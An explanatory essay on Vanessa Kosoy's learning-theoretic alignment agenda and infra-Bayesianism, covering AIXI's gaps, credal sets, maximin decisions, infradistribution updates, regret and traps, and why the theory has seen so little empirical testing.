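# Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda: why so little has been tested

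## What the learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism are

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Vanessa Kosoy started the programme and leads it. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan. Kosoy hopes researchers could use such a theory to model a proposed AI design mathematically and prove that it is aligned, or at least support that claim with a rigorous conjecture like those cryptography relies on. The agenda draws on statistical and computational learning theory, which study how much data and computation a learner needs.

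Infra-Bayesianism, the best-known part of the agenda, is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly. Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor. Many readers mistake it for the whole agenda, a confusion that Kosoy (2023) set out to correct in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018. In August 2020 she and Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism as a sequence of long technical posts. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor credits her with almost all of the ideas and theorems. In 2021 they added infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which the agent is part of the physical world and hypotheses cover which computations are running. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research,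 explains the extension. The status report on the whole agenda followed in April 2023. Since then Kosoy has posted three theoretical works: a master's thesis on an infra-Bayesian version of a standard gambling problem, a paper with Appel on robust decision making, and another on a new variant of online learning. Brittany Gelb's 2025 teaching sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, has replaced the 2020 posts as the recommended introduction. The first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent dates from May 2026.

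### AIXI and the gaps in it

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each one gets a prior weight that roughly halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it, so that simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, is a formal version of Occam's razor. As observations arrive, AIXI revises the weights by Bayes' rule, and it follows the policy (a complete plan, with an action for every possible history) whose average reward over all those environments is highest. In symbols, it picks the policy π that maximises

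Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over environments ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect in ν.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five gaps between this model and a usable theory of agents. The most obvious gap is computational, since no computer can run AIXI. Restricting the prior to fast programs, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" does, typically gives an agent that a computer could run in principle but not in any reasonable time. Near-optimal planning is feasible for some priors, such as those over Markov decision processes with few states (worlds in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action). But the results for these priors assume that every mistake is reversible, usually include nothing like Occam's razor, and cover worlds far simpler than the real one.

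Another gap is that AIXI does best on average over a vast ensemble of possible worlds, which doesn't guarantee that it does well in the one it is actually in. Kosoy wants a frequentist guarantee, meaning a proof that the agent comes to act near-optimally in every environment of a stated class. She equates this with learning, because on her account an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Infra-Bayesianism is mainly an attempt to provide such guarantees.

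Another problem is that AIXI's utility function depends only on what AIXI observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria. One could convert such a preference into a utility function over observations by taking the expected value of the unseen quantity given what has been observed. But this is an average over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about it need not hold in any one of them. Two agents with different sensors would also have no common terms in which to express a shared preference.

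AIXI also privileges its own viewpoint, because it rates a hypothesis as simple if a short program generates AIXI's own stream of observations. Physicists rate a theory as simple if its equations for particles or fields are simple. Even in a world with very simple physics, the equations for the colour value at each point of someone's retina would be very complicated. Kosoy calls this problem "Cartesian privilege" and proposes physicalism as a solution.

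The last gap is that AIXI provides no way to recognise agents. It describes what an ideal agent would do with a given utility function, but not how to examine an animal or a piece of software, decide whether it is an agent, and work out its goals. The naive method is to look for a utility function that the observed behaviour maximises. This fails because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour.

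### Why a realistic agent's hypotheses leave out the truth

If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment any nonzero weight, its predictions about what will follow from its own policy provably converge on the truth. Learning theorists call such a problem realizable. If the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, the problem is nonrealizable and this guarantee no longer applies.

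*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses one simple learner to show that what happens instead varies a good deal. The learner watches an endless series of coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. Its predictions follow Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to the bias. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, it converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that a fixed bias can do.

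Gelb's third sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the four heads, the count is five heads and two tails, so the learner gives heads a probability of 6/9, or 0.67, just before eight tails in a row. After those, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or 0.65, just before sixteen heads. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop coming up, and the counts don't even out until roughly a third of the way through the new run. Since the runs keep doubling, the stretches in which the learner favors the wrong side do too. More data cannot help, because the order of past flips is irrelevant to the next flip under every hypothesis the learner has.

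A richer set of hypotheses would handle this particular sequence, but Kosoy claims that no richer set solves the general problem. To plan well under a hypothesis, an agent has to find a good policy for it with a feasible amount of computation, which usually means that the agent can simulate the hypothesis. So every hypothesis in a workable prior takes less computation than the agent that handles all of them. But the real world contains the agent itself and other agents too. If Alice models Bob exactly, and Bob's thinking includes an exact model of Alice, Alice's simulation never ends. Even AIXI has this problem, because all of its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so a world with a second AIXI in it lies outside the prior. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy said that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", a false belief to which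 they assign probability one.

One reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process without being able to simulate it. In the reader's example, a hidden function takes a graph and returns the size of either its largest clique (a group of points all linked to one another) or its largest independent set (a group with no links at all). Both are intractable to compute in general, but a learner that can choose its own queries needs only one graph, with every pair of points linked. If the function returns the number of points, it measures cliques, and if it returns 1, it measures independent sets. A reply in the same thread accepted the example but called it contrived. According to the reply, the designer of a learner for an open world has to choose a very broad class of hypotheses without knowing the answer in advance, and it is extremely implausible that such a class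 could be feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right about the universe, though this is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

If no complete hypothesis can be true, an agent might do better with incomplete ones. One incomplete hypothesis about an infinite sequence of bits is that every even-numbered bit is zero, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Kosoy, who used a similar example on AXRP, represents such a hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are all zero with probability one. The odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips in some of these distributions, all ones in others, and a sequence that no computer could produce in still others.

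This set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed, meaning that it contains its limit points. A closed, convex set of probability distributions is called a credal set. Kosoy took the idea from imprecise probability, an older field with uses in mathematical economics, and she describes the link to reinforcement learning (the theory of agents that learn from rewards) as the main novelty of her work. An agent that holds a credal set has Knightian uncertainty about whatever the set leaves open, meaning that it assigns no probabilities there.

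Filan asked her why the agent should not stay Bayesian and average over the set. She answered that the average is a single distribution, which gives definite odds for every odd-numbered bit. If the agent can compute those odds, it is again certain that the odd bits follow some computable law, whereas the credal set commits it only to claims about the even bits.

Without a single distribution, a policy has no single expected value, so the agent needs another way to compare policies. A policy's lower expectation is its smallest expected value across the distributions in the set. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

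Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or take a safe payment of 0.45, and a winning bet pays 1. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval assigns heads a probability of 0.55.

| Option | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.4 | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.7 | Lower expectation | Bayesian's expected payoff |
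|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Bet on tails | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Safe payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The Bayesian bets on heads. The maximin agent takes the safe payment, because 0.45 is the largest of the three lower expectations. The maximin rule scores each option by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set, not by its worst outcome. A bet on heads can pay 0, but no distribution in the set makes that certain, so the bet scores 0.4 rather than 0.

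The example assumes that the agent must pick one option without randomising. If it could toss its own fair coin to choose its bet, it would win with probability 0.5 whatever the bias, which is better than 0.45. Diffractor treats any random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or an opponent may read it. An agent then benefits from randomising only if its hypotheses imply that the generator is sound.

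A maximin agent need not be pessimistic about everything, because it can hold a prior over several credal sets. It takes the lower expectation within each set and then averages across the sets in the ordinary Bayesian way. If the agent above gave a weight of 0.8 to the precise hypothesis that heads has chance 0.6, and 0.2 to the interval, the bet on heads would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the agent would take it. The agent learns by using evidence to shift the prior's weight among the sets. Kosoy says that if the real world lies inside one of them, the agent will eventually learn this and exploit it.

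The agent's guarantee requires the true environment to lie inside one of its sets, which is a much weaker requirement than being one of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses. The set of all distributions always meets this requirement, but it is useless because it guarantees nothing. Narrowing a set can strengthen the guarantee, but the set may then exclude the true environment. The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent has to choose sets between these extremes, much as the designer of a Bayesian agent has to choose a prior.

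Gelb uses a second example to show why worst-case reasoning suits an environment that contains another agent. Two yes-or-no questions each have a 1/2 probability that the answer is yes, and Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which one to ask. The player may bet on yes, bet on no or decline; a correct bet gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, sees even odds and a favourable payout, so he bets. But if the two answers are independent, he is right about both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask a question he gets wrong. His expected payoff is then 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set that contains every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. For any bet she could make, some member of that set gives a negative expected payoff. Declining gives zero under all of them, so she declines.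 Bob could also avoid this loss if he assumed that his choice of answer influences the true answer, but Gelb regards that as an odd causal structure to have to believe in.

### Infradistributions and the update

Credal sets are enough for an agent that fixes its whole policy in advance, but they cause problems for one that revises its beliefs along the way. Diffractor shows this with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails, whatever it says; on heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

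Before the flip, the agent can work out the best plan. If the coin falls tails, it should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin falls heads, it can say either "tails" or "heads". Saying "tails" makes the whole plan worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "heads" makes it worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The lower expectations of the two plans are 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so the agent should plan to say "tails" however the coin falls.

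Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions each environment on this fact, as a Bayesian would, and ignores the other branch. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both choices have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent is indifferent and no longer has a reason to carry out its plan. It has discarded the reward that each environment offered on the tails branch, which was 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. A poor result in REVERSE HEADS mattered more because of that difference.

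An infradistribution keeps this information. It is a generalisation of a credal set in which each member carries a scale and an added constant as well as a probability distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value that a member a gives to a reward function f in essentially this form:

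a(f) = λE[f] + b

Here E[f] is the ordinary expected value of f under the member's distribution, λ is the scale and b is the constant. Neither λ nor b is negative in this setting. The lower expectation is the smallest value of a(f) over all the members. When every member has λ = 1 and b = 0, it is the lower expectation of a credal set, and when there is only one such member, it is the ordinary expected value.

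The update has two steps, applied to each member separately. The agent first multiplies λ by the probability of the observed event under that member and restricts the distribution to the branch that occurred. It then adds to b the member's expected reward on the branches that did not occur, weighted by their probability. In the coin example, both environments begin with λ = 1 and b = 0. After heads, given the plan to say "tails" on tails, COPY has λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS has λ = 0.5 and b = 0.25. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These four values are the same as before the flip, so the agent says "tails", as it had planned.

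In the second step, the agent renormalises the set by shifting and rescaling it so that a constant reward of 0 again has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. In the example, it subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides the result by 0.5. The score of "tails" stays at 0.5, the score of "heads" drops from 0.25 to 0, and the order of the options does not change.

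Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency, which means that what the agent prefers after an observation agrees with what it planned to do in that event. To achieve it, an infra-Bayesian needs the reward function and its own plan for the other branches in order to compute b, whereas a Bayesian can update beliefs without considering goals. When the set has a single member, this extra information is unnecessary because b adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In the agenda, an agent that knows more still defers to a plan it made when it knew less because the guarantees cover a policy's performance measured from the starting point. An agent that departs from its starting plan can lose those guarantees.

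Kosoy told AXRP that she finds another description of the same objects more elegant. A probability distribution in effect maps reward functions to expected values, and this map is linear, meaning that the value of an average of two reward functions is the average of their values. An infradistribution is also such a map, but it has the weaker property of concavity, so the value of the average can be higher than the average of the values. In the coin example, a bet on heads scores 0.4 and a bet on tails scores 0.3, but an even split between them scores 0.5 because it is a hedge.

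### Regret and traps

Learning theorists usually state their guarantees in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses by comparison with the best policy for the environment. After T steps,

regret(T) = expected total reward of the best policy − expected total reward of the agent.

A regret bound limits how fast regret grows. If regret grows no faster than the square root of T, the loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the agent has learned. If it grows in proportion to T, the loss per step does not shrink towards zero. Gelb's coin learner is an example of the second case on the doubling runs. With a reward of 1 for each correct guess, the best policy guesses every flip correctly, while the fraction of flips the learner has missed so far stays between a third and a half in the long run.

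Because the true environment is not among the hypotheses, infra-Bayesian regret instead compares the agent's performance with the best lower expectation that any policy could achieve under a given credal set. This can differ widely from regret against the true environment. Suppose, in the betting example, that each flip's bias can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, regardless of the other flips' biases, and that the coin in fact stays at 0.7 throughout. Over 100 flips, an agent that always takes the safe payment collects 45, while an agent that always bets on heads can expect 70. The cautious agent therefore has a regret of 25 against the environment, which grows with every flip, even though it has no regret against its own hypothesis. Readers of an infra-Bayesian regret bound need to check which kind of regret it limits.

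Some classes of environments allow no useful regret bound of either kind, mainly because of traps, which are irreversible transitions that leave the agent unable to repair its mistake. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a state with a poor reward and action B to a state with a good one; in the other, the two are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has learned anything, and whichever action it picks, there is an environment in which it loses the difference in reward at every later step. Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was, which is false when a mistake is fatal. Credal sets do not remove the problem, because an ordinary environment is a credal set with one member for each policy, so the same example still applies.

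Even without traps, learning can be impractically slow. Kosoy describes a game in which the agent types bits into a terminal and earns a reward only when it enters the correct password; a wrong password sends it back to the beginning. A password of n bits takes about n bits to describe and about n steps to enter, but finding it takes on the order of 2^n steps. So no regret bound can depend only modestly on how complex the environment is and how long it takes to get around in it, although such a bound would seem natural.

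### Three grades of empirical contact

Researchers can use experiments to study a theory of this kind in several ways, and the differences matter when judging whether anyone has "tested" it.

- Implementation means running the theory's own algorithm. Aryal and colleagues did this when they programmed an agent that stores an infradistribution, updates it by the rule above and chooses by maximin.
- Measurement means estimating one of the theory's quantities in a system that its builders made without the theory, for instance by checking whether the choices of an ordinary trained network fit lower expectations better than averages.
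- A prediction test means risking a forecast that could prove false, such as a stated limit, published before training begins, on how fast the regret of a given type of agent will grow on a new set of tasks.

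## The case for completing the theory before experimenting

Kosoy agrees that AI alignment needs experiments, but unlike most of the field, she thinks the theory should come first. Without a theory of agents, she thinks, researchers cannot tell what their experiments on AI systems imply for systems that do not exist yet. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the argument briefly. She explained it at more length in a conversation with Will Petillo, which he published in December 2023 as *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*.

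### Extrapolating from data

An experiment on an AI system yields facts about that system, but alignment researchers mostly need facts about later ones, which will be larger, will work in new domains and may run on different algorithms. Extrapolating a trend to those systems is safe only if the mechanism behind the trend stays the same. Kosoy told Petillo that a trend can run into a phase transition, a sudden change like water turning to ice, with no sign of it in the earlier measurements. Developers may also switch to algorithms on which nobody has measured anything. In her view, purely empirical researchers look only one step ahead and so miss a danger that is three steps ahead.

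Researchers can often correct their mistakes after making them. Kosoy expects AI companies to handle jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and false answers this way, at least well enough to sell their products. But she worries about a failure that would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it.

Kosoy compares AI with climate change. Climate scientists know from physics why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they can forecast future temperatures, with some uncertainty over the number of degrees. Without the physics, they would have only two rising curves, one for carbon dioxide and one for temperature, and a sceptic could keep proposing other causes. She thinks AI researchers are in roughly that position. She also thinks a theory would make their data more informative. If it implied that almost all learning systems generalise wrongly from training data in a certain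 way, and researchers then saw this in real systems, a company could hardly dismiss it as a bug that the next version would fix. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* grants that theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful, even if the theory cannot produce numbers by itself. The climate comparison is limited, though, since physicists trust the greenhouse theory partly because they have measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the theory of agents has almost no evidence of that kind.

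Kosoy answers that the two subjects differ. A physicist has no substitute for missing data, whereas a learning algorithm is a mathematical object that a mathematician can study without running it. Mathematics cannot supply facts about the world the algorithm operates in, but she thinks physics and the other sciences may already supply enough of them. She told Petillo it was "very plausible" that mathematical inquiry could settle all the questions without empirical data, though she would still use data to speed up the work. This is the boldest claim in her case, and her own account of deep learning, described below, gives some reason to doubt it.

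### What a finished theory would provide

Cryptographers usually support a cipher's security by proving that anyone who broke it could also solve a problem, such as factoring very large numbers, that mathematicians have long tried and failed to solve. The cipher's security then depends on one stated assumption, that the problem is hard. The proof or conjecture Kosoy hopes for would likewise rest on a list of stated assumptions. Current arguments for an AI design are chains of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption.

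*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a provably secure protocol does not help a user whose password is their birthday. Even with a proof, someone would have to verify that the assumptions hold in the system as built, which might take knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. On this account, even a completely successful theory ends in empirical work, but it gives researchers a definite list of things to check.

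Kosoy also expects the theory to help people who never do a calculation with it. In her example, an engineer who knows the concepts of heat, work, temperature and entropy reasons better about engines, even informally. The concept of a trap may already help people reason about agents in a similar way, since anyone who knows it can ask whether a training scheme will present the agent with an irreversible choice before it has learned enough to choose well. The history of thermodynamics supports completing the theory first less well, because engineers had been running steam engines for about 150 years when Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865, and much of what the theorists set out to explain came from those engines.

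These arguments support having some theory. Her argument for a complete one is a dilemma that applies to any aspect of intelligent agency researchers do not understand. If an AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AI systems. If it has the aspect, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers who do not understand why or how the AI has the aspect are likely to miss. She therefore does not try to link each subproblem, such as nonrealizability, to safety separately.

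The dilemma depends on how small the target is. She argues that it is small because human values are complex, but nobody has measured it. The dilemma also concerns an AI powerful enough to defend the world, so it gives no reason to delay testing an unfinished theory on a problem with two actions and a few coin flips.

Kosoy means less by "completing" the theory than the word suggests. In an online discussion in the spring of 2025, she wrote that the theory of agents must be completed before anyone can judge with confidence which approaches to alignment are promising. When a commenter doubted that this was possible, she explained that information theory is complete in the sense she meant, because it exists and engineers can use it to design communication systems. She also mentioned computational complexity theory, in which the most famous conjectures remain unproven but researchers know exactly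 what complexity means and can determine it for many problems of interest. She added that "create" would have been a better word than "complete". By this standard the theory could be ready while many of its problems remain open, but it is hard to say in advance how an outsider could tell that it was ready.

This argument assumes that a compact theory of intelligence exists. In 2018 Kosoy offered one piece of empirical evidence that it does. Humans evolved in a prehistoric environment, yet they later landed on the moon. Kosoy argued that a collection of unrelated tricks, each fitted to one ancestral problem, would be vanishingly unlikely to work on problems so different, whereas evolution could have found a simple general algorithm by trial and error.

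A commenter proposed a position in between: intelligence is a large number of innovations, each of which helps a little over a fairly broad range of tasks, much as the human body has many useful features and no simple core. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, consisting of a spine, jointed arms and legs, and fingers, and that the rest mostly adds efficiency. She thought the in-between view plausible, but expected only a small number of the innovations to matter for coarse questions, such as whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time. The moon landing is strong evidence against a bag of unrelated tricks, but it does little to distinguish a simple core from a long list of broadly useful innovations, which would also have carried over to rocketry. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (Kosoy, 2023) responds to critics who doubt that the theory is possible by arguing that a competent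 civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at it before trying anything else.

### Why deep learning is not the focus

Petillo asked Kosoy why she works at such a general level when machine learning is so dominant. She answered that the agenda's subject is machine learning, in the sense of building models from data. Deep learning is one family of machine learning algorithms, those that use neural networks with many layers. Mathematicians have essentially finished the theory of some older methods, such as support vector machines, which classify data by finding the boundary with the widest margin. But they have no good account of why deep learning works, and engineers found most of its ingredients by trial and error.

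Theorists have proved that, for arbitrary data, sometimes no algorithm can find the right weights for a neural network in a reasonable time, even when some setting of the weights would fit the data perfectly. Yet deep learning succeeds on text, sound and images with much the same methods. Kosoy infers that the real world has some general property that makes it learnable. She guesses that the property has to do with composition, meaning that the world consists of parts and that processes on different scales of space and time can often be treated separately. Researchers have results for simplified cases, such as networks with two or three layers, but no mathematical description of the property.

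This is the reason for doubt mentioned earlier. If the world has such a property, people learned of it by running neural networks and seeing them succeed where the theorems allowed failure. No one had predicted it from existing physics.

Kosoy has other reasons for wanting a theory that extends beyond deep learning. Today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to advanced AI, and what it means for a system to be aligned does not depend on any particular algorithm. She also hopes to use the theory to design an AI that learns what people value, so the theory must include a mathematical account of people as agents.

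*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two more reasons: academic researchers already give deep learning theory a lot of attention, and a breakthrough there could make AI systems much more capable, which is a safety concern. Alignment researchers may still reasonably work on it, according to the agenda, if they are well placed to do so and have the discipline to censor themselves when necessary.

She leaves the subject to others even though it may bear directly on a central open problem of the agenda, which is to find what she calls a frugal universal prior. Such a prior would favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough to describe the real world, yet still be feasible to learn and plan with. She thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind large language models, already learn in accordance with such a prior. If so, researchers could look for it in existing systems as well as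 derive it.

Her theory could affect practice in three ways. If someone eventually explains deep learning, alignment researchers could combine that explanation with the theory of agents to draw conclusions about real systems. The theory might also lead to new kinds of AI algorithm that people understand from the start. Or it might guide design by analogy, as happened with deep Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of the expected long-run reward for each action in each state, and mathematicians have a theory of how it behaves. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so the theory no longer strictly applies, but the designers kept its central idea.

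Kosoy was once fairly optimistic about the first of these. Around 2021 she wrote that researchers would, more likely than not, have a "pretty good theory" of deep learning in a decade, a forecast that still has several years to run. *Quick Paper Review*, a commentary on a paper called *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describes widespread pessimism about such a theory among the people who build AI and among academics, including some who used to work on theory. In the independent AI safety community, it finds only three or four research groups that have not given up. The paper under review takes the opposite view, though the reviewer thinks it reads more like a manifesto than a neutral assessment. One of the paper's five lines of evidence is that theorists can solve some toy networks exactly and get insights that may transfer to large models. According to *Quick Paper Review*,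 most of these results are for linear or linearised networks, with recent progress on networks that have two layers or consist only of attention, the component that lets a transformer relate one part of its input to another.

### When experiments are supposed to start

In 2018 Kosoy presented the agenda's open problems as matters of definition and proof. One was to find and formalize an assumption about environments that would explain how a learner can learn enough to avoid a trap before reaching it. By April 2023 she had a plan whose final stage was a working system.

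The plan is built around Physicalist Superimitation, her proposed design for an aligned AI, since renamed Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which computations the universe is running and which of those are agents. It would identify its user among the agents from the pattern of cause and effect between the user and itself, and infer what the user wants. It would then choose the policy that best serves the user's goals on average over the hypotheses. This describes what the AI should optimise. Nobody yet has an algorithm that would do it, even approximately, at a feasible cost. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lays out the route to one in four steps:

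1. Solve the foundational problems, including the five gaps in AIXI.
2. Turn the informal design into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then into a model that people could conceivably build in some utopian scenario, for example if all capability research stopped and they had 100 years.
3. Answer the questions from outside computer science on which the design depends, partly in parallel with the step before.
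4. Build it.

When she wrote this, the design was still informal and the foundational problems had priority. She allowed the finished system to be either formally verified code or an algorithm only loosely based on the model, with a convincing argument that the differences do not matter.

She sounded more open to experiments in the interview that December. "I think we should definitely be doing both," she told Petillo. Ideally, she said, experimenters would find new phenomena for theorists to explain, and theorists would tell experimenters which questions are interesting. She said this exchange hardly existed in alignment, except in a few areas such as singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to neural networks whose researchers work much more closely with experimenters. She planned to set up an experimental group to work closely with her but had not got around to it. She already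 had questions on which she wanted to see experiments, though she did not say which. For the time being, she wanted any additional effort to go into theory, because it had fallen behind and had too few people working on it.

*AI Alignment Metastrategy*, posted four weeks later, states her conditions most clearly. She would stop as much other work on AI capabilities as possible and develop the theory until researchers could propose alignment methods with high confidence. They would design tests only then, choosing ones that would do as little harm as possible if the theory contained errors or its assumptions failed in practice. If a test showed problems, they would go back to the theory. They would otherwise run slightly more ambitious tests until they could deploy an AI system able to defend against dangerous ones. She wrote that there was "a long way to go" on the theory.

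Kosoy defends this order by comparing it with what she takes to be the plan of the more safety-conscious AI companies, which is to find a new capability by any means, align it, check the result and repeat. She has three main objections to that plan. News of the capability may reach less careful developers before anyone has aligned it. A sudden advance may make the previous alignment techniques useless. And to check the result, the company needs tools that reveal what an AI is trying to do, but it cannot know that the tools work unless it can compare them with a theory or some other reliable measurement. Theoretical discoveries can leak too, but whoever obtained one would usually still have to turn it into a working system.

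The objections about leaks and sudden advances apply to experiments with powerful systems. A test on a toy problem would easily meet her condition of minimal risk, so in her sequence only the requirement to develop the theory first would delay it. The interview suggests she may have meant something more permissive: experiments that give theorists something to explain can start at any time, and only tests of a proposed alignment method have to wait. If so, her two statements are consistent, but infra-Bayesian experiments could have begun in 2023 or earlier, and her order of work does not explain why they didn't.

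Her later statements did not bring experiments any closer. Around the end of 2024 she added a review to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in which she again named the shortage of competent researchers as the bottleneck. The work she listed as under way was all theoretical, covering languages for building complex hypotheses out of simple ones, infra-Bayesian regret bounds, and rewards that depend on things the agent cannot observe. She also mentioned a conjecture that a set of axioms might single out the maximin rule, which would largely settle worries about whether the rule is correct. Another researcher could have addressed the same worry by testing how maximin agents perform. Her preference for axioms fits her view that the richness of a theory is itself evidence for it.

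### What she declines to discuss in public

The 2025 online discussion was about an idea raised by Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, to develop safer AI technology that companies might choose to adopt. A commenter suggested that an infra-Bayesian version, to compete with large language models, would probably have to be a change to how developers train a language model to act as an agent, or to the software around the model, that made it more cautious in unfamiliar situations. The commenter expected few of the theorems to carry over to such a system.

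Kosoy replied that she did not usually regard safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI, and that her best guess remained Physicalist Superimitation. She did not want to speculate in public about heuristic implementations of infra-Bayesianism, which borrow its ideas without its guarantees, because she thought such speculation was "exfohazardous", forum slang for harmful if it spreads. The commenter accepted this but said that the conversation could then go no further.

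She had taken the same position before. In 2023 she told Petillo that she would rather not speculate about what would make AI more powerful, and *AI Alignment Metastrategy* orders the research so that results with direct uses for AI capabilities come as late as possible. The policy is reasonable if one shares her view of the risk, but it makes the lack of published implementations harder for outsiders to interpret.

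To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks a research group is equally likely to have a workable idea for an implementation or not. If a group with an idea would publish within five years with probability 0.8, then five years of silence has probability 0.2 if the group has an idea and 1 if it doesn't. After that silence, the outsider's probability that the group has an idea should fall from 1/2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. If a group with an idea would publish with probability 0.1, because it considers publication dangerous, the same silence should lower the outsider's probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

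So outsiders should not read much into the lack of published schemes for competitive infra-Bayesian systems. They also have no grounds to credit the agenda with unpublished ones, because Kosoy did not say that she had any and nobody else can check or criticise a private idea. Her reticence explains much less about why there are so few small demonstrations, because it concerned heuristic versions, in a conversation about competing with language models. Aryal and colleagues evidently saw no bar to publishing their agent for toy problems.

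### Who does the work

Kosoy worked in the software industry for years before she turned to alignment, mostly as an algorithm engineer and team leader in computer vision. The lack of implementations is therefore unlikely to be because she has trouble writing code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, supported her research at first, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her work on it full time. She now lists herself as research lead at CORAL, a research group, and director of AI research at ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. She is also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, a university in Israel, and says her doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL and ALTER.

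Kosoy has tried repeatedly to bring in more people. In 2022 she advertised for a mathematician and for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism, and announced a prize at ALTER. In 2023 she became a mentor at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes the aim of her track as a robust mathematical description of systems that behave like agents, leading to provably aligned ones. Her scholars have produced theory, including Hanna Gabor's article on how infra-Bayesian agents might bargain and Ali Cataltepe's on measuring computation time in one of the agenda's formal languages. She also put her lectures for the winter 2024 group online.

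Kosoy told Petillo that war had forced her to postpone an internship programme in Israel. In February 2025 she proposed her own mentorship programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship*, then added that it would not take place that year for lack of funding and pointed applicants to the PIBBSS fellowship, where she also mentors.

For the PIBBSS fellowship of summer 2026, she was looking mainly for doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and had to have proved original, nontrivial theorems. The typical project was to write a fuller or more rigorous account of an existing idea in the agenda, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. She did not ask for programming or experimental experience.

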